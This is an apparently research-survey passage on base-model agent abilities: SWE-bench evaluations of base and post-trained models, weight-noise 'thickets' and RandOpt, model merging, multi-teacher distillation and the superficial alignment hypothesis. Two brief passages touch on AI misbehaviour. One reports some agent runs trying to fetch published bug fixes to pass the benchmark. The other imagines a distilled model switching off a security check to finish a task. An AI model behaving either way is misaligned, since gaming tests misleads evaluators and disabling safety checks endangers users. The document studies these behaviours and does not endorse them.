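The results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base show how unevenly its success is spread. Suppose that it had the same 34.2% chance of fixing each of the 500 bugs on every attempt. The probability of at least one success in eight attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.342)^8 \approx 0.965$$

and the probability of eight successes would be $0.342^8$, or about 0.0002. The model would fix about 482 bugs at least once and would probably fix none of them every time. It actually fixed 281 at least once and 67 every time.

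The model therefore fixed 67 bugs in every run, 214 in some runs, and 219 in none. Its pass@2 is 42.8%, and the share of paired attempts in which both succeed is twice pass@1 minus pass@2, or about 25.6%. So if one run fixed a bug, another run on that bug succeeded about 75% of the time. The same calculation gives 77% for MiMo-V2.5 and 33% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Any programmer facing a mixture of easy and hard bugs would produce a gap of this kind, so the gap alone is not evidence of separate skills. The 214 bugs in the middle group are more informative about how the model's skills are organised. On average, the model fixed each of them in about four of eight runs, so it had the skills that the repair required but did not always combine them. The 219 bugs that it never fixed are harder to interpret. Pass@k was still rising at the end, from 50.2% with four attempts to 56.2% with eight, so further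 attempts would probably have fixed some of them.

The 67 bugs fixed in all eight attempts are evidence against the strongest form of the claim that skills are unorganised before post-training. To fix a bug every time, a model has to read the right code and make an edit that leaves the program working, in an order that works.

### When the behaviour appears in training

Qin and colleagues also applied ASAP to saved versions of their own 30-billion-parameter base model, recording 4,000 runs per version. Training had five stages. The first used general text in passages of up to about 8,000 tokens. The second used higher-quality data, including questions with answers and examples of following instructions, but no agent records. The third added agent records and lengthened the passages to 32,000 tokens. The last two kept the agent records and lengthened the passages to 128,000 and then 256,000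 tokens.

During the second stage, the share of steps that the scaffold could parse rose from 88.8% to 99.4%, and the share of tool calls that were valid rose from 79.8% to 97.1%. By the end, the model could operate the scaffold almost without error, but still only 36.3% of runs produced a change that could be applied to the code, and only 10.15% fixed the bug.

The success rate rose from 10.15% to 27.3% in the third stage. By then the model tested its work in 65.6% of runs, produced a usable change in 63.9%, and was much less likely to repeat commands in a loop. The fourth stage raised the success rate to 29.95% and the fifth to 30.65%. So the model learned to issue correct commands well before it learned to combine them into a repair. That order fits the view that models learn skills first and coordination later, but this model learned much of the coordination before post-training.

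Over the last third of the third stage, ASAP success rose by 4.4 points, while the combined score on conventional tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code rose by only 0.09. In the second stage, which used data suited to such tests, the combined score rose by 2.3 points and ASAP success by only 0.7.

This experiment introduced agent records and longer passages together, so it can't separate their effects. Singhal and colleagues come closer by comparing mid-training with and without agent records, using passages of 256,000 tokens in both cases. Across six scaffolds, the model averaged 48.1% on SWE-bench Verified without mid-training, 49.9% with mid-training but no agent records, and 59.8% with mid-training that included them. Longer passages and natural software data added less than two points, while the agent records added about ten. These results come from single training runs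 and were measured after fine-tuning, not on the base models, but they suggest that the agent records helped more than the longer passages.

### Base and post-trained models compared

Qin and colleagues compared how the base and post-trained versions of two of the six models behaved on SWE-bench Verified. All figures are percentages of runs, except those in the third row, which are percentages describing what the model did after a failed test.

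| Behaviour | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base → post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the bug | 34.2 → 49.4 | 37.7 → 74.0 |
| Tested its work | 85.9 → 96.8 | 76.8 → 99.8 |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8 → 63.8 | 28.3 → 57.3 |
| Submitted explicitly | 20.6 → 52.2 | 26.8 → 89.0 |
| Ended with no change to the code | 22.6 → 13.0 | 34.7 → 1.6 |

Both base models usually ran tests but seldom responded to a failed test with a valid new edit. The post-trained versions made such edits about twice as often. This difference matters for the thesis because revising after a failure combines testing and editing, two skills the base models already had.

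The base models also often failed to submit working fixes. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base fixed the bug in 34.2% of runs but submitted its work in only 20.6%, so in at least 13.6% of runs it produced a working fix and did not submit it.

The two base models failed in different ways. In a closer study of 300 runs per model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was quicker to edit, but only 44% of its changes fixed the bug. The failed changes often broke something that had worked or altered the wrong part of the program. When MiMo-V2.5 made a change, it was right 63% of the time, but it was more likely to keep exploring until the run ended.

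This suggests that post-training also helped the two models in different ways. A run can fail because the model changes nothing or because its change is wrong. Over the full set of runs, 58% of MiMo-V2.5-Base's changes fixed the bug. If post-training had only made it produce changes as often as the finished version does, still with 58% of them working, its success rate would have risen from 37.7% to about 57%, roughly half of the gain to 74.0%. The same calculation for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B accounts for about four of its 15 points, so most of its gain came from better changes. The calculation assumes that the bugs a model left untouched were no harder than the others. They probably were harder, so it probably overstates the gain from making changes more often. The better changes could reflect greater skill at writing code, better use of failed tests, or both, and the figures can't separate the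 two.

### Borrowed steps, different scaffolds and remembered fixes

A base model's work may be orderly partly because a post-trained model supplied the first three steps. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base fixed 33% of the 100 sampled bugs with those steps and 24% without them. MiMo-V2.5-Base fixed 42% with them and 28% without them. A quarter to a third of the measured success therefore depends on the supplied steps. Taking the steps from a different post-trained model changed the scores by at most three points, so the result depends little on which of the two models supplied them.

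The opening steps show the model how to lay out its work, but they can also point it towards relevant files, which it is supposed to find itself. Steps from a different bug would show the layout without revealing those files. Qin and colleagues varied the number of steps and the model that produced them, but always took them from the bug the model had to fix. The lower scores are therefore the safer estimate of what these models do alone, and they are still well above zero.

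They also conflict with the claim in *Before They Can Solve* that base models score near zero on SWE-bench Verified because they cannot operate the scaffold. The interface probably explains the conflict, since the paper's ten models include Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. ASAP's 4% score with JSON shows that the same model can fall close to zero when the format suits it badly. A near-zero score in an ordinary scaffold is therefore weak evidence that a base model lacks the underlying ability.

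The comparison with post-trained models has a similar weakness. Qin and colleagues ran the base versions with ASAP and the post-trained versions with the original SWE-agent scaffold, so they call the comparison descriptive. A change of scaffold alone can produce differences as large as the ones they found. One of the fine-tuned models that Singhal and colleagues tested fixed 42.1% of the bugs with the Codex scaffold and 59.7% with OpenHands, a wider gap than the 15 points between the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The post-trained version's score in this comparison is also about 20 points below its score in *Before They Can Solve*.

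In a smaller experiment, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on the same 70,000 examples and tested them with SWE-agent. The two weakest models' scores rose from about 7% to about 19%, while Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 21.9% to 24.6% and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's from 34.2% to 37.5%. One explanation is that light fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to work as an agent, which the stronger base models could already do. This explanation is tentative because the experiment covered only four models and involved a change of scaffold.

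A model might also repair a bug by finding or remembering the published fix. Qin and colleagues searched the commands from 24,000 runs for attempts to reach the internet and found them in 144 runs. Only 17 of those appeared to be looking for the solution, too few to affect the results. The search does not cover memory, and a base model could have read the public fixes during pre-training. If Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base remembered the fixes for some of the 67 bugs it always repaired, those successes are weaker evidence that it can coordinate skills.

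### Agent records on both sides of the boundary

The results also depend on what companies now include in pre-training. *APTBench* uses "pre-training" for every stage before post-training and notes, citing the GLM-4.5 report, that some of the base models it tested had been trained on data chosen for agent work. These models therefore didn't learn to act as agents from ordinary text alone.

ROME, an open agent model built on Qwen3, had extensive training in agent skills before post-training officially began. *Let It Flow* (2025) calls this phase "agentic continual pre-training" and describes two parts. The first used about 500 billion tokens, mostly of separate software tasks such as locating a bug, repairing it and writing a test. Larger models wrote out the reasoning for some of these tasks. The second used about 300 billion tokens of records in which stronger models, including Claude, carried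 out whole tasks in simulated environments. The records included mistakes and their corrections. Both parts used the ordinary next-token prediction loss.

This curriculum follows the thesis closely, since it teaches separate skills first and then how to combine them. *Let It Flow* says that the second part develops the ability to form intentions and maintain goals over time, yet the team places both parts before supervised fine-tuning. Whether ROME became an agent in pre-training depends on whether we classify the stages by name or by the kind of data used, since ROME learned by imitating finished agents, as models do in supervised fine-tuning. The team measured ROME's score of 57.4% on SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it does not show how much each stage contributed. Agent tasks, again produced by stronger models, made up 70% of the fine-tuning data.

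Singhal and colleagues treat agent records in nearly the same way during mid-training and fine-tuning. In mid-training, they put the records into the chat format they use for fine-tuning and compute the loss only on the agent's own turns, so about a tenth of their mid-training is in effect supervised fine-tuning. They divide the records between the two stages partly for practical reasons, keeping the best for fine-tuning and using the rest in mid-training. In an early trial, they also computed the loss on the computer's responses, as is normal in next-token training. After fine-tuning, that version fixed 27.5% of the SWE-bench Verified bugs, compared with 37.8% for the version trained only on the agent's turns.

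Other teams report large gains from mid-training on agent records. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports that a Qwen3-Next model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 50.3% to over 61% during mid-training. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) reports that mid-training helped even when followed by extensive fine-tuning on agent records. Its larger model scored 58.5% without reinforcement learning, compared with 48.6% for Kimi-Dev, an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning.

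Post-trained models produced many of the records, so pre-training on them can teach a new model what older models learned in post-training about ordering their work. A base model from 2026 can therefore show coordination that first arose in an older model's post-training. Its success under ASAP shows that its own post-training did not create that coordination, but it does not show that text prediction alone would have produced it.

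The clearest evidence about training on ordinary text comes from Qin and colleagues' own model at the end of its second stage, before it had trained on any agent records. It fixed 10.15% of the bugs when given the borrowed opening steps, but its training had already included examples of following instructions. The NVIDIA model without mid-training is a second case, since its pre-training data contained almost no agent records. But it succeeded only after fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens, mostly records of agents at work, whereas the mid-training run contained about ten billion tokens of such records.

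## Specialist models near the pre-trained weights and how they are combined

In the last section, a base model fixed many of the bugs in some runs but not in others. Careful training might make such a model more reliable, but Gan and Isola (2026) tried a much cruder method in *Neural Thickets*. They added random noise to all of a language model's weights, tested the altered copy on a task, and repeated this with fresh noise. For large models, more than half of the copies scored at least as well as the original. Gan and Isola call a neighbourhood of weights full of improved copies a thicket.

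If better specialists are that common near the original weights, post-training may only have to find and combine them. Later researchers reproduced the score improvement but dispute that it comes from specialists.

### Counting the improved copies

Let $s(\theta)$ be the score of a model with weights $\theta$, and let $\epsilon$ be random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The solution density is the probability that a noisy copy beats the original by at least a margin $m$:

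$$\delta(m) = P_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[\,s(\theta+\epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\,\right]$$

Gan and Isola set $\sigma$ to 0.005 and made 500 copies of each Qwen2.5-Instruct model, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

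These shares are less impressive than they look. A margin of zero counts ties, so a model unaffected by the noise would have a density of 100%. If the noise only changed which questions a model got right, about half of the copies would match or beat the original by chance. Larger models may have higher densities simply because they tolerate noise better, but that alone cannot explain why the share of copies that gained at least 5% also rose with model size. Gan and Isola suggest that high density may also partly explain why training on spurious rewards sometimes works.

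Their second measure, spectral discordance, shows whether the same copies do well on every task. They ranked 500 copies on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story ordering and chemistry, then calculated the correlation $C_{jk}$ between the rankings for each pair of tasks. With $M$ tasks, the discordance is

$$\mathcal{D} = 1 - \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{j \neq k} C_{jk}$$

If three tasks had correlations of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, the average would be 0.2 and the discordance 0.8. A discordance of 0 means the same copies lead on every task. At 1, a copy's rank on one task does not, on average, predict its rank on another. The maximum is $M/(M-1)$, or about 1.17 for seven tasks, and occurs when the rankings oppose each other as much as possible.

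Discordance rose steadily with model size, and Gan and Isola conclude that the copies are specialists that gain on some tasks and lose on others. Discordance alone can't establish this, because it compares the copies with one another. They could all beat the original on every task and still have high discordance. Measurement error also pushes the value towards 1, because luck on one test is unrelated to luck on another.

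### Why varied training matters

Gan and Isola also produced a thicket in a much simpler network, which predicts the next value of a curve from the values before it. They trained it on straight lines, sine waves, sawtooth waves and several other shapes. They then made 1,000 noisy copies of the network, gave each copy the beginning of a straight line, and compared how the copies continued it.

Adding small amounts of noise to an untrained network hardly changed its output, and none of the noisy copies came close to the line. When the network had been trained on all the shapes, its noisy copies continued the line in many ways that resembled those shapes, and the best ones followed the line closely. A network trained only on straight lines was already almost perfect, so noise could not improve it.

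After the mixed training, the network could not reliably identify a shape from a short stretch of curve, because the same stretch can fit several shapes. Noise made some copies more likely to draw straight lines. Copies selected on one set of curves also did better on new curves of the same type, so the selection had picked out a general tendency. Selecting these copies is elicitation, because the network had already learned to draw lines. Gan and Isola leave open whether varied data also produces thickets in language models.

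### RandOpt and its distillation

RandOpt is a training method based on these random changes. In the main experiments it works as follows:

1. **Sample.** Make 5,000 copies of the model, each with its own noise at a standard deviation of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. **Select.** Score every copy on 200 training problems and keep the best 50.
3. **Vote.** Have all 50 copies answer each new question, and return the most common answer.

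The method computes no gradients, and no copy's score affects how the others are made. Its main drawback is the compute it needs after training, because every new question requires 50 answers. Gan and Isola therefore distilled the 50 copies into a single model. The copies answered 500 training problems, which gave 25,000 worked solutions. The researchers kept only hard problems, where more than half of eight trial answers were wrong, and fine-tuned the original model on their solutions. This added about 2% to the training compute.

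| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Original | RandOpt, 50 votes | Distilled into one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 58.8 | 76.4 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 79.8 | 87.1 | 84.3 |

The distilled model kept about 91% of the gain at the smaller size and 62% at the larger. Gan and Isola compare it only with the original and the full group of 50, not with a model fine-tuned on the original's own solutions, so it is unclear how much the noisy copies contributed.

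The larger model reached 83.2% after reinforcement learning with the same training computation, but it gave only one answer per question. An evolutionary search combined with 50 votes reached 87.9%, slightly more than RandOpt. Much of RandOpt's advantage may therefore come from voting.

### Format, reasoning and voting

Gan and Isola split the 3-billion-parameter model's GSM8K gains into two parts, using a strict checker that accepts an answer only in the required format. In this test, RandOpt selected from 3,000 copies and scored 86.7%. Of that, 19.0 points came from questions the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 from questions it had answered incorrectly. RandOpt lost 0.7 points on questions the original had right.

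By these figures, the original model scored about 56% with the strict checker, far below the 79.8% in the table, so the size of the format gain depends heavily on how the answers are marked. The 12.3 points are also weaker evidence of better reasoning than they seem, because they come from a vote of 50. Voting can correct errors even when no single voter reasons better than the original model.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, confirmed that RandOpt improves scores, then replaced the noise in the weights with random token biases. They left the network unchanged and gave each "copy" a fixed random bonus or penalty for every token in the vocabulary. One copy might be slightly more likely to write "therefore" on every question, and another to write "7". They selected 50 sets of biases and held a vote, as in RandOpt. They also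 tried plain voting, with 50 random answers from the unaltered model and no selection.

| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, accuracy (%) | Original | RandOpt | Token biases | Plain voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 27.0 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 38.2 |
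| MBPP (short Python programs) | 62.8 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 |
| ROCStories (story ordering) | 64.0 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| USPTO (chemical reactions) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |

Across four models and seven tasks, RandOpt and the token biases showed no statistically significant difference in 22 of 28 comparisons. Of the other six, RandOpt was better in three and the token biases were better in three. Plain voting was nearly as good for Olmo 3 on most tasks, but selection mattered more for weaker models. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score rose from 12.5% to 24.9% with plain voting, 33.2% with RandOpt and 40.4% with token biases.

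The two teams got very different results for plain voting. Gan and Isola reported 66.8% on Countdown with the same Olmo 3 model, compared with 85.0% for RandOpt. Dufour and colleagues, using Gan and Isola's released code, got 92.0% for plain voting. RandOpt's large advantage over plain voting disappears with the second figure.

Some of the apparent experts had no useful expertise. On the USPTO task, which involves sorting chemical reactions into ten classes, RandOpt raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score from 6.3% to 31.9%, exactly the score for always choosing the most common class.

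### How good are the individual copies?

If there are specialists near the original weights, a single selected copy should outperform the original on new questions. In the RandOpt experiments on GSM8K, the best copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 67.9%, nine points above the original. Later tests found smaller gains. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search with 1,000 copies of that model. The best copy improved GSM8K accuracy from 61.5% to 66.1% on average. MATH-500 accuracy fell from 41.0% to 39.8%, even though the copies had beaten the original on the questions used to select them.

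Dufour and colleagues' best copy of Olmo 3 for Countdown gained 11 points on the problems used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones. In another test on new problems, selected copies averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen copies 69.4% and the original 67.7%. That the random copies slightly outperformed the original is consistent with a high solution density. But the selected copies were hardly better than the random ones, so testing on 200 training problems did little to identify the best copies.

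Searches occasionally find much better copies. Cendra and colleagues also used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new change to the weights based on earlier scores. One of ten runs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct found a copy that scored 34.5% on Countdown, compared with 15.5% for the original. Later runs did not find it again.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) had mixed results in a larger replication, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*. For each of 18 models, they made 300 noisy copies at several noise levels, kept the 20 that did best on GSM8K, and tested those on new questions. Twelve models had at least one improved copy, but on average only a fifth of the 20 were still better than the original.

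Gröger and colleagues explain the successes by a constant shift in the network's internal activity, one that is the same for every input. They had found that such a shift is often enough to make a model do a task well, and they suggest that random noise in the weights sometimes happens to produce a similar one. If so, random search should succeed more often when a wider range of shifts works. The evidence fits this prediction, since they found improved copies 17% of the time in the quarter of cases with the widest range and none in the quarter with the narrowest.

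This account is compatible with Dufour and colleagues' because a lucky shift could improve a single copy even if most of RandOpt's overall gain comes from voting. Neither possibility is settled for the largest models, since Dufour and colleagues tested models only up to 7 billion parameters and the highest density was at 32 billion.

### Neighbouring models are not parts of one model

Most of the paper's evidence comes from models that had already been post-trained, although its subtitle is *Diverse Task Experts Are Dense Around Pretrained Weights*. Five of the six language models in the main RandOpt experiments were instruction-tuned, as were the Qwen2.5 models used to measure how density changes with model size. These results show what lies near a finished assistant's weights, but they provide little evidence about what exists before post-training.

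The exception is the base version of Olmo 3 7B. In Gan and Isola's tests, RandOpt raised its MATH-500 score from 31.3% to 59.3%, close to the 60.6% that the Instruct version scored without RandOpt. The Countdown score rose from 9.8% to 30.2%, but the Instruct version scored 64.8%. The MBPP score rose from 29.1% to 40.5%, compared with 65.9% for the Instruct version. The base model had 50 votes per question, while the Instruct version had one answer. Even with that advantage, small random changes recovered nearly all the benefit of post-training on MATH-500 but far less on the other two tasks.

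Each specialist is a complete model with its own weights, and it exists only after someone adds the noise, so the experiments also don't show that a base model contains many specialists. The word "cat" is one letter away from "car" and "cut", but it doesn't contain either of them. A thicket shows how little a model has to change to favour one task over another. The earlier experiments on arithmetic and stored facts are better evidence about the parts inside a model.

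### Merging weights

The simplest way to turn several specialists into one model is to average their weights. This failed for RandOpt's copies. When Dufour and colleagues averaged 50 selected copies of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the resulting model scored 68.4% on Countdown, less than two points above the original, while a vote among 50 copies scored 91.7%. On MATH-500, the averaged model did slightly worse than the original.

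The reason is that the noise mostly cancels out. The selected copies' changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, so the average of 50 of them is only about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 14%, as large as a single change. The averaged model is therefore close to the original.

Fine-tuned specialists are better candidates for merging because training gives their changes a consistent direction. Wortsman and colleagues showed in *Model soups* (2022) that averaging several fine-tuned versions of a model can improve accuracy without making the model slower. In *Editing models with task arithmetic* (2023), Ilharco and colleagues worked with task vectors. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning on task $i$ and its original weights $\theta_0$:

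$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_i \tau_i$$

The constant $\lambda$ controls the size of the combined change. If one task vector increases a weight and another decreases it, the changes partly cancel and both skills may suffer. Yadav and colleagues developed *TIES-merging* (2023) to reduce this interference.

Merging can put several skills into one model, but it sums weights without regard to how the merged model behaves. A model merged from a programming specialist and a research specialist may be able to do both jobs but fail to switch from searching to writing code at the right time. The ability to coordinate the two skills has to come from the original model, one of the specialists or further training.

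### Learning from several teachers

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation combines specialists by training on their behaviour. A new model, the student, learns from several specialised teachers. It is "on-policy" because the student practises on its own responses. In the usual form of the method, each training step goes as follows:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher assigned to that kind of prompt computes its own probabilities for the next token at every point in the student's response.
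3. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

For a prompt $x$ and the student's response $y$, a common loss is

$$\sum_t D\left(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}(x)}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $y_{<t}$ is the response before token $t$. Suppose that a test has just failed, and the student gives a probability of 0.6 to submitting the work anyway and 0.4 to making another edit. If the programming teacher's probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 0.75. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

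The programming teacher thus shows the student how to continue from situations the student gets into, including its own mistakes. In RandOpt's distillation, the student instead imitated finished solutions written by the noisy copies. A teacher trained for conversation could shape the student's tone, and one trained for safety could shape its refusals. In each case, the student learns the teacher's choices on the training prompts. It doesn't necessarily develop the teacher's internal mechanisms, and it may not pick up abilities those prompts don't require.

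Beam, a recent 501.3-billion-parameter model from the AI company Reflection, is built this way. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training an "agentic expert" and then merging experts with on-policy distillation. The agentic expert's training covers software engineering, command-line work, mathematics and science, competitive programming, web search, professional office work and general tool use. Post-training therefore combines these skills in one teacher before the merging starts. If Beam can combine web search and coding in a sensible order, it may have learned this from that teacher, and the merging may only have preserved the ability.

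Beam is also a "mixture of experts", which means that its network contains 256 components called experts, and only some of them process any given token. These are different from the experts that Reflection merges, which are trained models.

### Does one set of weights make one agent?

The number of sets of weights doesn't reliably show how many agents there are. RandOpt produces one answer by counting votes from 50 models, each with its own weights, but voting doesn't give the models shared goals. Andreas trained a small encyclopedia network with a single set of weights, and it imitated three kinds of author with conflicting beliefs.

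A student trained by several teachers could end up in a similar state. If it matched each teacher perfectly on that teacher's prompts, it would act like the programming teacher when writing code and like the conversation teacher when chatting, and it would keep any differences in character or priorities between them. Teachers trained from the same base model probably have a lot in common, which reduces this risk, and the student's shared weights may carry habits from one kind of task to another. But the loss rewards agreement with the assigned teacher and doesn't directly reward consistency between tasks.

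Prompts that involve two specialities are the hardest case. For example, a user might ask the model to finish a program when the quickest way is to switch off a security check. The programming teacher might switch it off, while the safety teacher might refuse. If only the programming teacher scores such prompts, the student learns to switch off the check. If neither teacher's prompts include anything similar, the student's choice depends on how it generalises from what it learned from both.

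Separate scores for programming and conversation cannot show how a merged model handles these cases. A better test would present the same conflict in a chat and during a long programming task, and compare the model's choices. Reflection runs safety evaluations in both conversational and agentic settings, but unless the underlying requests are matched, a difference in refusal rates could come from the test cases rather than the setting.

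## How much information post-training adds

On one mathematics test, randomly changing a model's weights and taking a vote among 50 of the altered copies gave nearly all the benefit of post-training, which suggests that post-training sometimes adds little. Researchers have tried to measure how much it adds, first by counting training examples and then by counting bits.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

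In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities during pre-training, and that post-training teaches it which formats to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pre-trained model into an assistant.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote 200 of them. The prompts varied widely, but the responses shared the style of a helpful assistant. Human judges compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65%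 with OpenAI's DaVinci003. LIMA also did better than Alpaca 65B, which was fine-tuned from the same base model on 52 times as many examples.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further and changed no weights. Their method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and the same three example answers before every question to show the base model how an assistant writes. On a set of 1,000 instructions, strong base models with URIAL matched or beat their post-trained versions, Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat.

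Lin and colleagues compared base and post-trained models by having the post-trained model write an answer and checking how the base model ranked the token chosen at each position. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were the base model's first choice and 92.2% were among its top three. The exceptions were mostly words that convey style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot".

These percentages understate what post-training changes. In a 200-token answer, about 16 tokens would fall outside the base model's top three, and one of them can determine the rest of the answer. If "cannot" replaces "can", the model refuses a request it would have carried out. The base model is also given everything the post-trained model has written so far, so its later choices agree with the post-trained model's partly because the earlier tokens steer it toward the same answer. For an agent, a few tokens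 may determine whether it submits its work or makes another edit.

### Scores that keep rising

LIMA and URIAL did well in tests of conversation, where style counts for a lot. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tasks with checkable results. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or questions that combine two facts. Accuracy $P$ rose roughly as a power of the number of examples $D$:

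$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 5, every tenfold increase in examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. Accuracy can't keep rising this way forever, since it is capped at 100%, but it was still rising after a few hundred examples, when the hypothesis suggests it should have flattened.

Two versions of Llama 3 8B show why conversation tests had not revealed this. The version fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples scored 14.7% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, while the version fine-tuned on 1,000 mathematics problems scored 46.5%. But GPT-4o judged the LIMA version's answer better on 84.4% of the questions and the mathematics version's better on 0.24%.

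Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes into types. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. They conclude that the later gains come from better reasoning. The statistical evidence for this is thin, because the total number of mistakes correlated closely with both types ($r^2$ of 0.98 for reasoning and 0.93 for formatting in mathematics), and they compared only a few versions of each model.

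Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether post-training organises skills. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended and wrote a two-step question about each, such as "Who is the father of Spotify's most-streamed artist of 2023?" They had already fine-tuned one copy of the model on 2,700 questions about older facts, which taught it to write out the steps. They then gave the new facts to that copy and to the base model, either through further fine-tuning or in the prompt.

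| Accuracy on two-step questions (%) | Without the new facts | Facts learned by fine-tuning | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Copy trained to write out steps | 27 | 55 | 71 |

The trained copy scored higher throughout, but it also started higher. Learning the facts by fine-tuning added a similar amount to both models, 28 points for the trained copy and 25 for the base model, while reading them in the prompt added 44 and 22. So the earlier training mainly helped the model combine facts it could see. Some of that help was only in answering properly, since the base model got just 49% of the *one-step* questions right with the answer in front of it. But a base model fine-tuned on the LIMA examples reached 48% on the two-step questions with the facts in the prompt, still 23 points below the trained copy, and conversational style can't explain that gap.

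Interconnects favours elicitation but calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong, because drawing out a latent ability can take a lot of data and change a model's behaviour profoundly. On that view, a rising curve shows that elicitation takes a lot of data, not that the skill is new. *Represented but misread* (2026) suggests that the hypothesis may also be true of only part of the network. It finds that the hypothesis fits how models represent a text, but that some models have less of this information available at the point where they answer.

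### The shortest program that does the job

Much of the disagreement comes from the words "knowledge" and "capabilities", which the original hypothesis left undefined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity measured in bits. A task $T$ consists of a range of possible inputs, how likely each one is, and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of the task at performance $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ that scores at least $\delta$:

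$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems on its own would presumably be very long, because it would have to contain rules for reading English as well as for arithmetic. If the program can call on a model with weights $\theta$, it may need only a few lines. The complexity given the model is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

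and the difference, $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, is the information the model contains about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that for many tasks of practical interest, the first number is large and the second is small.

No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and kept the shortest at each score. They used three methods:

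- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt, with or without an explanation of the task, and puts it before each question. URIAL is an example.
- **Training data.** The program contains compressed examples. It unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
- **Weights.** The program contains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, and attaches them to the model.

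The model itself compresses the prompts and examples, and each token adds its next-token loss, converted to bits. Text that the model predicts well therefore adds few bits. Standard software libraries and the computation needed to find or run the program add none.

This puts earlier arguments on one scale. LIMA stressed how few examples post-training needs, and other papers stressed how few weights it has to change. In these tests, prompts were usually best at the shortest lengths, training data at medium lengths and adapters at the longest. Counting changed weights can greatly overstate the information added. Even at one bit per weight, updating all 3 billion weights of SmolLM3 would take 3 billion bits, about a hundred times the size of the compressed mathematics data.

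### From 4,358 bits to several gigabytes

The three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K with an empty prompt. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. If that program used a prompt, as the shortest ones mostly did, roughly 3,700 of those bits were the Python script, which left about 650 for the prompt. That is too few to teach arithmetic, so the model must already have had nearly all the ability it needed, and the prompt specified what kind of answer to give.

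Higher scores took far more information. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as long as the one that reached 72.2%. Much longer programs did not score substantially higher. In answer to Raghavendra and colleagues, Vergara-Browne and colleagues use these figures to argue that a model can be easy to adapt to a good score but hard to adapt to an excellent one. If so, both findings hold, and how "superficial" post-training is depends on the target score, which any claim about it has to include.

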